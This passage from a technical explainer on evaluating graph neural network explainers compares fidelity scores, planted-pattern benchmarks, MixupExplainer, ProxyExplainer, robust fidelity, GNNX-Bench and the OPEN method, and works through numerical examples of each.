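Faber and colleagues proposed three new benchmarks, also using artificial graphs, in which the network has fewer ways to predict correctly without using the intended evidence. In one, some nodes are infected, and the network has to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node. The correct explanation is the shortest path between the two, and the benchmark only uses nodes with a single shortest path. The evidence isn't redundant, because half of the path is not enough to work out its length. A rule that picks the nearest edges will also include many that lead elsewhere. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Faber and colleagues evaluated several gradient-based methods, GNNExplainer, and PGMExplainer, which is a different method from PGExplainer.

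*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* automates the idea with ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs along with their correct explanations. It is designed to rule out redundant evidence, trivial explanations and weak networks, and it can also produce graphs that resemble particular kinds of real data. But a generator controls only the data, not the training. Even if it makes the intended evidence the easiest way to predict the label, high accuracy suggests but doesn't prove that the network used that evidence.

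Another approach is to give the network a known flaw and see whether the explainer finds it. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* does this with the MixMotif dataset, in which a setting, γ, controls how strongly the type of base graph correlates with the type of pattern. At γ = 0 the two are unrelated, so the network has to use the pattern. At γ = 0.7 the base graph is also a good clue, and the network can become biased towards it. The researchers tune each explainer on the unbiased network, then apply it with the same settings to the biased one. The exact correct explanation for the biased network is unknown, but a good explainer should highlight the base graph more than it did for the unbiased network. An explainer that kept highlighting the pattern would score well on an ordinary planted-pattern test but hide the bias from the user.

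This design avoids the main weakness of the standard datasets by changing the network and checking whether the explanation changes with it. It also prevents researchers from tuning an explainer until it returns the answer they expect. It can show whether one explainer exposes a bias more clearly than another, but it can't show which edges a particular prediction used.

Readable networks such as DT+GNN can supply that missing answer key, since the correct edges come from the network's own rules. The more recent experiment by He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), with red, blue and grey neighbours, can also supply one, because the task is simple enough to say how each edge affects the prediction. It also shows that scoring depends on which of the edges the network used are included in the answer key. GNNExplainer gave almost no weight to the edges that opposed the prediction, which counts as a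 mistake if the key includes every edge the network used, but is correct if the key includes only edges that supported the prediction.

The remaining option is to test explanations on the network itself, without comparing them with the planted patterns. In the journal version of their paper, Luo and colleagues removed edges from BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid in order of the weights each explainer gave them. The network's accuracy fell faster with PGExplainer's ranking than with GNNExplainer's. This result supports PGExplainer's lead on these two datasets without assuming that the network uses houses or grids. The same test can be run on any graph, even if nobody knows the right explanation.

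## Fidelity scores and the problem of unfamiliar subgraphs

Fidelity scores compare the network's original prediction with its predictions on parts of the graph. Like the edge-removal test, they need no planted pattern. But they depend on predictions for fragments, which may look nothing like the whole graphs the network was trained on.

### The three scores

The score fid− measures how much the prediction changes when the network receives only the explanatory subgraph, so it tests sufficiency and should be low. The score fid+ measures the change when the subgraph is removed, so it tests necessity and should be high. Graph explanation faithfulness (GEF) compares the network's full output on the subgraph with its output on the whole graph, and despite the name, a high GEF means an unfaithful explanation.

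If ŷ is the label that the network predicts for the full graph G, the scores for one graph are:

- fid−, label version: 1 if Φ(G_S) ≠ ŷ, otherwise 0
- fid−, probability version: P(ŷ | G) − P(ŷ | G_S)
- fid+, label version: 1 if Φ(G − G_S) ≠ ŷ, otherwise 0
- fid+, probability version: P(ŷ | G) − P(ŷ | G − G_S)
- GEF: 1 − exp(−KL), with KL = Σ p_c log(p_c/q_c), where p_c and q_c are the probabilities of class c on the full graph and on G_S

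Researchers average these over many graphs, so the label versions give the share of predictions that change.

Suppose a network gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. With subgraph A alone the probability is 0.70, and with A removed it is 0.40. With subgraph B alone it is 0.98, and with B removed it is 0.60.

| Score | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| fid−, label | 0 | 0 |
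| fid−, probability | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| fid+, label | 1 | 0 |
| fid+, probability | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| GEF | 0.110 | 0.081 |

For A, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) = 0.116, so GEF is 1 − e^(−0.116) = 0.110. B scores better on sufficiency, and A scores better on necessity.

B's fid− is negative because the network is more confident on B than on the full graph. If lower is always better, B scores better than a subgraph that reproduces the original prediction exactly, which would score 0. This favours GNNExplainer, whose loss also rewards raising the label's probability. *GInX-Eval* (2023) avoids the problem by taking the absolute value of each difference, which gives B a score of 0.08. GEF is also biased, because for any one graph its KL term equals the cross-entropy in PGExplainer's published loss minus a constant, so GEF and that cross-entropy rank subgraphs in the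 same order.

Some papers measure the change against the true label instead of the predicted one. The result is the same with two classes and absolute values, but may differ with three classes. If the network wrongly predicts class 2 for a class 1 graph and then predicts class 3 from the subgraph, the label score measured against the true label shows no change, because both predictions are wrong.

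The names and signs also vary. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses "probability of sufficiency" for the share of predictions that stay the same when the model is given only the subgraph, which is one minus the label version of fid−. Its "probability of necessity" is the label version of fid+. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fidelity+ as adding the top-ranked features to an empty input, and Fidelity− as removing edges in order of importance. Readers therefore need to check each paper's formula before comparing scores.

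### Matching subgraph size

An explainer can get a low fid− simply by keeping most of the graph. Suppose a molecule has 20 bonds, and the network predicts "mutagenic" exactly when both bonds of its one nitro group are present. An explainer that picks bonds at random would get these average scores:

| Bonds kept | fid−, label | fid+, label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.195 |
| 10 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
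| 18 | 0.195 | 0.995 |

With just two bonds, a perfect explainer would have a fid− of 0 and a fid+ of 1. But a good explainer that returned two bonds and found the nitro group in three-quarters of molecules would have a fid− of 0.25, worse than picking 18 bonds at random.

Scores therefore mean little unless every method returns subgraphs of the same size. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: A Taxonomic Survey* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compares methods at sparsity levels of 0.6 and 0.7, where the explanation leaves out 60% or 70% of the graph. The explainers generally beat a baseline that uses random importance scores. Explanations with the same sparsity can still differ greatly in size, since a sparsity of 0.7 keeps 6 edges of a 20-edge graph but 60 edges of a 200-edge graph. Fixing the number of edges avoids this, and plotting the score at several sizes shows whether one method's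 lead depends on the size chosen.

### Correct explanations with a fid+ of zero

Matching sizes does not help when a graph contains redundant evidence. Suppose a network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95 if a molecule contains a nitro group or an amino group, and 0.05 if it contains neither. For a molecule with both groups, the probability versions of the scores are:

| Explanation | fid− | fid+ |
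|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 0 | 0 |
| Amino group | 0 | 0 |
| Both groups | 0 | 0.90 |
| An unrelated carbon bond | 0.90 | 0 |

The nitro group is a correct explanation because it is enough for the prediction, but its fid+ is no better than that of an unrelated carbon bond. Only their fid− scores differ, and combining fid+ and fid− can hide that difference. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of fid+ and 1 − fid−, which is zero for both.

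The average fid+ therefore depends on the data as well as the explainer. If 40 of 100 mutagenic molecules contain both groups, an explainer that always returns one correct group has a label fid+ of 0.60.

### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Papers on explainers use "out of distribution" for two separate problems. One arises because explainers and fidelity calculations run the network on altered graphs, such as a subgraph cut out of a molecule or a whole molecule with fractional edge weights. These graphs may be unlike anything in the training data, even when the original molecule comes from the training set, so the network's predictions for them may be meaningless.

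The other problem is that the input graph itself may differ from the training graphs. For example, a network trained on small molecules may receive a large one, or an explainer trained on one group of graphs may have to explain predictions on another. OPEN addresses these shifts in the input, while MixupExplainer, ProxyExplainer and robust fidelity address unfamiliar subgraphs.

A fragment can be much smaller than the training graphs. The 4,337 molecules in MUTAG average about 31 bonds, and the nitro group has two. Suppose every training molecule had at least ten bonds. A network could then learn to predict "mutagenic" only for graphs with a nitro group and at least ten bonds, without losing training accuracy. Given the nitro group alone, it would predict "harmless", so the correct explanation would get the worst possible fid−. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph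 Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) constructs a similar example with a ring and a minimum number of edges.

This also happened with a real molecule from the MUTAG dataset. A deliberately wrong subgraph scored better than the correct explanation on both measures, with a lower fid− (−0.030 against 0.627) and a higher fid+ (0.697 against 0.619).

### MixupExplainer

Unfamiliar fragments affect explainers as well as scores, because GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn from the network's predictions on partial graphs. Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, complete each explanation with part of another graph before running the network:

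1. Take the graph that needs explaining, a, and draw another graph, b, at random, whatever its label.
2. Use the explainer to weight the edges of both graphs.
3. Combine a's explanatory subgraph with b's remainder.
4. Join the two pieces with a few random edges.
5. Run the frozen network on the mixed graph, compute the cross-entropy with a's label, and adjust the explainer.

A nitro group from one molecule is thus attached to the rest of another. If the nitro group is the reason for the prediction, the network should still predict "mutagenic".

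The method works with either explainer. To measure how unfamiliar the fragments were, the researchers compared the network's embeddings of full graphs with its embeddings of the correct explanations and of the mixed graphs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The table also shows each explainer's AUC against the planted patterns, without and with mixing:

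| Dataset | Similarity, explanation alone | Similarity, mixed graph | GNNExplainer's AUC | PGExplainer's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.574 | 0.940 | 0.884 → 0.890 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.483 | 0.644 | 0.682 → 0.788 | 0.829 → 0.955 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.683 → 0.690 | 0.762 → 0.774 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.629 | 0.810 | 0.379 → 0.501 | 0.679 → 0.712 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.579 | 0.901 | 0.660 → 0.869 | 0.679 → 0.920 |
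| MUTAG | 0.775 | 0.852 | 0.539 → 0.612 | 0.843 → 0.871 |

Mixing barely helped on Tree-Cycles, where the explanations were already familiar to the network, but helped a great deal on BA-2Motifs, where they were not. This fits the idea that unfamiliar fragments were harming the explanations, although the BA-Shapes results fit it less well. The gain for PGExplainer on MUTAG is much smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.08. The scores without mixing were also low. Luo and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.926 for ordinary PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs, slightly higher than its score here with mixing.

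The mixing weight λ makes the results harder to interpret. In the mixed graph, a's edges have weights λM_a and b's have weights A_b − λM_b, where M_a and M_b are the explainer's weights and A_b is b's adjacency matrix. Setting λ = 1 gives the procedure above. The best result on BA-2Motifs came at λ = 0.1, where an edge in a's explanation has a weight of at most 0.1 and every edge of b keeps at least 0.9. The network then receives almost all of b, including the pattern that mixing is supposed to remove. Mixing still beat the ordinary method at λ = 1, so the basic idea does not depend on a small λ.

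The paper proves that mixed graphs are at least as close to the original distribution as bare explanations are, but the proof assumes that explanations and remainders occur independently. In real molecules, though, a functional group usually has typical surroundings, so attaching it at random to another molecule can create an implausible structure. The proof also assumes that the explainer has already found the right subgraphs. Early in training it has not, so the remainder of graph b may still contain the evidence for b's label.

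### ProxyExplainer

ProxyExplainer, introduced in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, completes the explanation with an altered version of the rest of the same graph. This avoids the assumption of independence. It relies on auto-encoders, networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it.

1. Weight the edges with an explainer network that works like PGExplainer's.
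2. Rebuild the explanatory subgraph with one auto-encoder.
3. Pass the remainder through a variational auto-encoder, which adds random variation to the compressed version before rebuilding it.
4. Add the two rebuilt parts together to get a "proxy graph".
5. Run the frozen network on the proxy graph and adjust the explainer so that the prediction matches the label.

The auto-encoders have their own training loss, which is lower when the proxy graphs resemble the original edge by edge. They train for several rounds between updates of the explainer.

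To check whether the proxy graphs looked familiar, the researchers used the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. They computed it for three statistics, including how many edges the nodes have, and added up the results. On MUTAG, the distance from the original graphs was 1.032 for the correct explanations, 0.813 for PGExplainer's explanations and 0.317 for the proxy graphs. The method also had the highest AUC on all six datasets:

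| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | MixupExplainer | ProxyExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.977 |
| Benzene | 0.485 | 0.793 | 0.611 | 0.845 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.551 | 0.660 | 0.811 | 0.934 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.574 | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.758 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.644 | 0.734 | 0.906 | 0.935 |
| BA-3Motifs | 0.511 | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.960 |

MixupExplainer did worse than ordinary PGExplainer on Benzene, a set of real molecules. The paper attributes this to the independence assumption.

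Rebuilding the remainder from the same graph can hide the explainer's mistakes. If the explainer misses the nitro group, the group stays in the remainder, and a good auto-encoder will rebuild it in the proxy graph. The network then still predicts "mutagenic", so the explainer gets little signal that it missed something. Only the random variation counters this, by sometimes damaging evidence that the explainer left out. The high AUCs suggest that this was enough on these datasets.

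### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues change the score instead of the explainer. Their robust fidelity removes a random part of the graph, leaving a graph close to the original:

- Robust fid+ removes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 10% and keeps the remainder whole.
- Robust fid− keeps the explanation whole and removes each edge of the remainder with a probability of 10%.

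Both scores average the fall in the label's probability over 50 random draws. Removing everything instead of 10% would give the ordinary scores.

To see the difference, suppose the network that requires at least ten bonds gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95 when its rule is met and 0.05 otherwise. Consider a molecule with 20 bonds and two candidate explanations, the nitro group and a pair of unrelated carbon bonds.

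| Explanation | fid− | fid+ | Robust fid− | Robust fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 0.90 | 0.90 | about 0 | 0.171 |
| Two carbon bonds | 0.90 | 0 | 0.171 | 0 |

Ordinary fid− gives both explanations the same bad score because neither fragment has ten bonds. The robust version gives them different scores. When the carbon bonds are the protected explanation, the nitro group loses at least one of its two bonds in 19% of draws, and each time the probability falls by 0.90, so the average fall is 0.171.

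To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues took the correct patterns and damaged them by deleting some edges and adding others. A good score should get steadily worse as the damage increases. They measured this with a rank correlation, which should be −1 for fid+ and 1 for fid−. These are the results for a standard graph convolutional network:

| Dataset | fid+ | Robust fid+ | fid− | Robust fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
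| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |

The ordinary scores worked reasonably well only on BA-2Motifs. The robust scores were almost perfect on all four datasets, but the result depends on the share of edges removed. On Tree-Cycles, removing more than 20% of the explanation reversed the correlation for fid+.

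With GIN, another type of GNN, both robust scores ranked the explanations on Tree-Grid in almost exactly the reverse of the expected order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this dataset, but its test accuracy was 97%, higher than the other network's 94%. GIN may also not rely on the planted grids, in which case they would be the wrong standard for judging its explanations and the scores could be right.

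Robust fidelity does not solve the other problems with fidelity scores. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it still doesn't account for the explanation's size, so a whole graph can still get a trivially good score. Redundancy also remains a problem. In the molecule with both a nitro and an amino group, the nitro group's robust fid+ is still zero because the amino group stays intact. Robust fid− also becomes less sensitive. If each group has two bonds, an unrelated explanation scores only 0.032, because the prediction changes only when both groups lose a bond in the same draw.

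Different explainers can also get very similar robust fidelity scores. In the ProxyExplainer experiments on MUTAG, robust fid− was 0.145 for ProxyExplainer and 0.148 for both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, although their AUCs ranged from 0.682 to 0.977. Robust fidelity also took about 4 to 17 times as long to compute as ordinary fidelity in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

### Size, noise and random seeds in GNNX-Bench

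GNNX-Bench, a benchmark by Kosan and colleagues, takes the highest-ranked edges from each explainer at a range of explanation sizes and measures their sufficiency, which is one minus the label version of fid−. No method was best on every dataset. GNNExplainer was among the best overall, and PGExplainer consistently did worse than the other trained explainers, although it usually did better in the tests with planted patterns. Kosan and colleagues point out that GNNExplainer has an advantage on this measure because it optimises sufficiency directly for each graph. The measure also uses bare fragments, so it has the same weakness as ordinary fid−.

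Adding edges sometimes lowered PGExplainer's sufficiency on the small version of MUTAG, which has 188 molecules. An added edge can push the prediction the wrong way, depending on which edges are already there. A comparison at a single subgraph size can miss these drops.

PGExplainer did better on stability. Kosan and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. When they added random edges to the input graphs, PGExplainer's explanations changed less than GNNExplainer's. They also ran each explainer with three random seeds and kept ten edges each time. The table shows the average similarity across the three pairs of seeds, and its last column gives the estimated similarity between two random sets of ten edges in a graph of average size.

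| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (4,337 molecules) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The high figures for AIDS are less impressive because its graphs average only 16 edges. On IMDB-B, GNNExplainer's ten-edge explanations from two different runs typically shared about three edges. Their sufficiency hardly changed, however, which Kosan and colleagues take as evidence that many graphs have several equally good explanations.

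This instability makes it hard to use GNNExplainer to compare networks. On the large version of MUTAG, its explanations for two different types of GNN had a similarity of 0.42 to 0.43, only slightly below the 0.47 between runs with different seeds on the same network. Most of the apparent difference between the networks could therefore come from GNNExplainer's random starting weights.

### Retraining the network

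Another way to avoid the problem of unfamiliar fragments is to train a new network on them. Kosan and colleagues trained one set of networks only on the explanatory subgraphs and another only on the remainders. They then divided each new network's accuracy by that of the original.

The networks trained on explanations usually did not reach the original accuracy, even with ten edges per graph. The networks trained on remainders stayed close to it, although the explainers had marked the missing edges as the most important. This was true for both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Kosan and colleagues conclude that the explainers "hardly capture the real cause of the GNN predictions".

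The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. A network trained on the remainders can learn to use evidence that the original network did not use. If the original relied on nitro groups and many mutagenic molecules also contain amino groups, the new network can learn to recognise the amino groups, and the explanation of the original network would still be correct. The result shows that the data contain plenty of other evidence for the labels, so an explanation of one network's prediction may leave out much of what predicts mutagenicity.

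In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) also retrain networks, but test them on graphs from a different distribution. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is based on the idea that a pattern that causes the label should still predict it when other properties of the graphs change.

1. Divide a dataset into four groups by one property, such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary network on one group.
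2. Find the most common connected subgraph in an explainer's output, and mark every place where it occurs in the positive graphs.
3. Train a new network on the same group, with a penalty for being sensitive to unmarked nodes.
4. Test both networks on the other groups. EGS is the percentage by which the new network's accuracy exceeds the ordinary network's.

The study trained 11,200 networks and covered eight explainers. When the researchers marked the correct patterns themselves, a graph attention network improved by up to 10.6% on synthetic graphs and 10.4% on MUTAG. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the study reports the best result among the three test groups each time. On MUTAG, most explainers' patterns also improved results, but by much less.

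On the synthetic dataset TRIANGLE, where the pattern is a triangle, many explainers scored zero. Their most common subgraph was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. Every node was then marked, so the penalty had no effect and the new network trained just like the ordinary one. A zero may therefore reflect how the study combines explanations more than the quality of each one. PGExplainer was one of two explainers to score above zero on three of the four groups.

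EGS also measures something different from fidelity, because an explainer can get a low EGS for correctly revealing a network's flaw. If the network relies on a misleading pattern, a faithful explanation will show that pattern, and a new network trained to focus on it will probably do badly on other groups of graphs.

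## OPEN: sampling subgraphs from inferred environments

OPEN is a trained explainer like PGExplainer. Trained explainers in particular have trouble with graphs that differ from their training data, and Zhang and colleagues designed OPEN to handle such graphs.

Suppose every mutagenic molecule in PGExplainer's training set contains a nitro group, and the network classifies a new molecule as mutagenic because of an amino group. PGExplainer was not trained to give amino bonds a high weight, so it may rank them low and highlight an irrelevant part of the molecule. GNNExplainer avoids this problem because it has no training set of its own.

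Some researchers argue that an explainer only has to be faithful on the kind of graphs the network was trained on. Zhang and colleagues reply that graphs unlike the training data are common in fields like finance and healthcare, and that explaining a network's mistakes on them could help people improve it.

### What an environment is

OPEN sorts its training graphs into environments, meaning sources of data that each have their own distribution. The idea comes from research on classifiers that keep working when the data change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a classifier can learn to recognise grass and then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows are on grass in one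 and 90% in the other. Each country is an environment. The link between cows and grass varies between them, but the shape of a cow does not, so a method that looks for stable links will rely on shape. Shuffling the two sets together removes the evidence that the link with grass varies.

Researchers usually assume that one part of each graph determines the label and that the environment shapes the rest. Zhang and colleagues' clustering relies on this division and on the two parts being independent, although they call their causal model "non-assumption".

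An explainer should report the features a network uses, even if they include the grass that a good classifier should ignore. OPEN therefore needs environments mainly to cover more kinds of graph, and it can do that without identifying what causes the label.

### Sorting the training graphs

In Arjovsky and colleagues' setting, the environments are known because someone recorded where each photograph came from. OPEN has to infer them:

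1. Describe each node by its number of edges and, where available, its category. A network based on the Weisfeiler–Leman procedure then repeatedly combines each node's description with those of its neighbours, much like message passing. Pooling the results gives one structural embedding per graph.
2. Group these embeddings with K-means. This algorithm places K centres, assigns each graph to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its graphs, and repeats.
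3. Look for node features that depend on the environment. OPEN groups the nodes by their type and their graph's label, then compares each feature's distribution across the groups. If the distributions are similar, the feature carries little information about type or label, so OPEN attributes it to the environment.
4. Pool these features over each graph and run K-means again.

OPEN assigns each graph a structural environment and a feature environment. Zhang and colleagues set K to 4 for the citation network Cora and 5 for Motif, a set of artificial graphs with planted patterns. For Cora, this allows up to 16 combinations of the two environments.

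The feature test in step 3 would not assign the grass to the environment, because grass is much more common behind cows than behind camels and its distribution therefore differs between the labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure cannot completely exclude features with a misleading link to the label, and they add a check within each cluster.

OPEN also estimates which nodes determine the label. For all the nodes that share an environment and a label, it computes the variance of their structural embeddings and the gradient of that variance with respect to each node's embedding. It treats nodes with large gradients as related to the label. For n embeddings h_i with mean m, the gradient is 2(h_i − m)/n, so the rule selects the nodes furthest from the average. If four nodes have the values 1, 1, 1 and 5, the gradients are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, and the rule selects the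 last node. This could find a small, unusual pattern in a uniform graph, but the rule would assign a pattern that made up most of the graph to the environment, because it would lie close to the average.

OPEN deletes some edges at random and measures how the distance between the graph's embedding and its cluster centre changes. It assigns edges whose deletion changes this distance a lot to the environment part. None of these steps uses the predictions of the network that OPEN is explaining.

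### Can clustering find the real environments?

The clusters need not match the environments in the data. Cora's training graphs come from 10 environments or 3, depending on how the benchmark splits the dataset, but OPEN uses 4 clusters for both splits. Motif's training graphs come from 3 environments, and OPEN uses 5 clusters. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity*, found a similar mismatch with GREA, another method that separates graphs into a label part and an environment part. Clustering GREA's environment parts gave five groups on a dataset with three true environment types.

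There is also a theoretical obstacle. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, consider graphs made of a pattern and a base, each of which agrees with the label most of the time:

| | Pattern agrees with label | Base agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Environment 2 | 80% | 70% |
| Both pooled equally | 80% | 80% |

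Anyone who knows the environments can see that the pattern is the stable clue. But in the pooled data, the pattern and the base predict the label equally well, and the data would be the same if the base were the stable clue. Chen and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm must fail in one of these two cases. They also found that MoleOOD and GIL, which infer environments, did worse than ordinary training. Avoiding the problem requires an extra assumption, for example that the same part of the graph tracks the label more closely in every environment.

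This result undermines OPEN's inference about which nodes determine the label, but it matters less for the explanation, because OPEN can run the network on the pattern and the base separately and check which one preserves the prediction. Even rough clusters could help if they lead OPEN to learn from a wider variety of graphs.

OPEN assigns each new graph to the nearest existing cluster centre, so it treats a graph from an entirely new environment as if it came from one of the old ones. To generalise beyond the training data, OPEN combines node embeddings from different environments during training. This creates new combinations of existing parts, but it can't produce a chemical group that never appeared in the training molecules.

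### From embeddings to probabilities

OPEN next runs the frozen network on the full graph to get node embeddings h_i and pools them into a graph embedding h_G. Each environment also has an embedding, which starts random and changes during training.

A conditional variational auto-encoder then tries to remove the influence of the environment. Its encoder takes h_i and the environment embedding e_i, and returns a mean μ and a spread σ. OPEN draws a new embedding from them:

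z_i = μ + σ · ε

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.8, for example, z_i is 1.4. A decoder has to rebuild h_i from z_i and e_i, while a KL penalty discourages z_i from carrying more information than it needs. Since the decoder already has e_i, repeating information about the environment in z_i adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. What remains in z_i should therefore be mostly what the environments have in common. A similar encoder turns h_G into a graph-level embedding, z_G.

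Two small networks then give each node and each edge a probability of belonging to the explanation:

P(v_i) = f(z_G, z_i, e_G) and P(e_ij) = g(z_G, z_i, z_j, e_G)

where e_G averages the graph's two environment embeddings. Including z_G removes one of PGExplainer's limitations. Because z_G summarises the whole graph, OPEN can give a nitro group's bonds different probabilities depending on whether a distant amino group is present.

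### Sampling a subgraph and checking its label

OPEN learns these probabilities by trial and error:

1. Draw nodes at random according to their probabilities, up to a maximum number.
2. Draw edges using a combination of the node and edge probabilities, up to a density limit. Remove any node left without an edge.
3. Run the frozen network on the subgraph.
4. If the label matches the one for the full graph, raise the subgraph's probability. Otherwise, lower it.

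Every edge is either present or absent, so the network never receives the fractional weights that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer use. The loss for step 4 is

L_MI = −Σ 1[Ỹ = Y] log P(G_S) + Σ 1[Ỹ ≠ Y] log P(G_S)

Y is the network's label for the full graph and Ỹ is its label for the subgraph. 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. P(G_S) is the product of the probabilities of all the nodes and edges in the subgraph.

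Suppose OPEN draws a nitro group with the probabilities in the table below. Their product is 0.118, so the loss is −log 0.118 = 2.14 if the labels match and −2.14 if they don't. For simplicity, let each probability be the sigmoid of its own free parameter, and take one gradient step of size 0.1:

| Part | Before | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen atom | 0.800 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
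| Each oxygen atom | 0.700 | 0.706 | 0.694 |
| First bond | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.590 |
| Second bond | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.488 |
| Whole subgraph | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.110 |

In OPEN itself, the probabilities come from shared networks, so each update also changes the probabilities of similar nodes and edges in other graphs.

Zhang and colleagues present L_MI as a way to maximise mutual information. Its gradient has the same form as the score-function estimator, a standard tool in reinforcement learning that is also known as REINFORCE. For a reward R, the estimator uses the identity

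gradient of E[R] = E[R · gradient of log P(G_S)]

Here R is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The gradient is taken only through the explainer's probabilities, so OPEN doesn't need to compute how the network's output would change if an edge were slightly weaker. It can therefore use hard subgraphs, unlike PGExplainer, which needs the smooth weights of the concrete distribution.

The disadvantage is a coarse learning signal. With two classes, a subgraph that gives the original label a probability of 0.51 gets the same reward as one that gives it 0.99. Every part of the subgraph also gets the same reward, so it takes many draws to tell which parts are useful. Training makes only one pass over Cora's graphs and ten over Motif's. If OPEN draws one subgraph per graph in each pass, each Cora graph contributes a single match or mismatch, and the explainer has to learn mainly from what different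 graphs have in common.

### Why the update can keep irrelevant edges

P(G_S) includes a factor for each part that OPEN kept but none for the parts it left out. The full probability of a random subgraph would also include a factor of 1 − p for each omitted part, as in the distribution from which Ying and colleagues derived GNNExplainer. Without those factors, L_MI only approximates the score-function method.

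This can inflate the probability of irrelevant edges. Suppose 90% of the sampled subgraphs match the original label whether or not they contain a certain edge. OPEN raises the edge's probability nine times out of ten when the subgraph contains it, and L_MI leaves the probability unchanged when the subgraph doesn't. The probability therefore rises on average, even though the edge makes no difference. If L_MI included the missing factors, the updates from subgraphs without the edge would cancel this rise.

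Redundant edges show the same effect. In the earlier example where either of two edges preserves the prediction, every subgraph with at least one of them matches. OPEN therefore raises the probabilities of both edges and tends to keep both, unless a size limit prevents it. Zhang and colleagues concluded from an ablation that L_MI adds some irrelevant structure to the explanations.

Default classes are even harder to explain. If a network predicts "harmless" unless it finds a nitro group, almost any piece of a harmless molecule will get the same prediction as the whole, so L_MI gives little basis for choosing among them.

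Unfamiliar fragments are also a problem for OPEN. The network that needs at least ten bonds to predict "mutagenic" would predict "harmless" from the nitro group alone, so OPEN would lower the probability of the correct explanation. MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer are meant to prevent this by completing the fragment, but Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping explanations close to the training distribution makes explainers worse on shifted graphs. OPEN may cover more kinds of input graph than those methods, but it doesn't make the network's predictions on small fragments more reliable.

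### The other loss terms

OPEN adds seven terms to L_MI:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction regularisation (L_RR) | Lower a subgraph's probability in proportion to how much worse the network predicts from it |
| Node auto-encoder loss | Rebuild the node embeddings while limiting the information in z_i |
| Contrastive loss | Keep graph embeddings similar within a class and different between classes, despite changes of environment |
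| Last action rewards | Reward updates that improved the explanations since the previous pass, and penalise those that made them worse |
| Causal regularisation | Train a second decoder to predict which parts OPEN has linked to the label, which refines the environment embeddings |
| Hinge regularisation | Keep the explanation a better predictor than the remainder |
| Node count regularisation | Keep the explanation small |

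L_RR accounts for how much the network's loss changes, which L_MI does not. It multiplies the subgraph's probability by the difference between the network's loss on the subgraph and its loss on the full graph. If the correct label's probability drops from 0.95 on the full graph to 0.70 on the subgraph, the difference is 0.357 − 0.051 = 0.305. L_MI would still raise this subgraph's probability because the label matches, while L_RR would lower it slightly.

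L_RR and L_MI can conflict when the network's prediction is wrong. Zhang and colleagues define the loss in L_RR as the one used to train the network, which normally compares a prediction with the true label. Suppose the network gives a mutagenic molecule only a 0.3 probability of being mutagenic and so predicts "harmless". A subgraph that raises this probability to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.98, so it scores better under L_RR. But it also reverses the prediction that OPEN is meant to explain, so it counts as a mismatch under L_MI. This conflict matters because explaining mistakes is one of Zhang and colleagues' main reasons for developing OPEN. Comparing each prediction with the label the network originally predicted would avoid it.

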